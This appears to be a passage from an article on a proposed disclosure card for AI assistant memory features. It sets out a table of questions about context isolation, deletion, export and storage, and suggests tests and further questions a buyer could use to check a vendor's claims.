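| What evidence shows that information stays within its proper context? | Rules for projects, locked chats and temporary chats, without test results |
| How can users inspect, edit and permanently delete memories? | Detailed steps, and a summary that may be incomplete |
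| How can users control what the system remembers? | Settings, direct requests and a trained reluctance about sensitive topics |
| How can users export memories to another system? | No export described on the main help page |
| What control do people have over where memories are stored? | Nothing about location on the main help page |

The second question is easy to overlook. Answering it requires evidence that, for example, something Ruth says in a private project doesn't surface in one she shares with colleagues. A tester could check this by planting a fact in the private project and asking for it in the shared one.

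The card is at an early stage. Mozilla has published a template and a completed example for a fictional system, and opened a three-week comment period. It also offers HEAMS, an open-source framework for running the tests that would supply the card's evidence. Buyers can rerun these tests to check a card that a vendor may have filled in with marketing claims.

None of the six opening questions is about why a system recalled one memory and not another, though the longer card covers how a system works. A buyer who expects complaints like Ruth's could add two more questions. First, which records of past recall decisions does the vendor keep, for how long, and who may read them? Second, what happens to a memory when the system stops using it, and can the user tell an unused memory from a deleted one?
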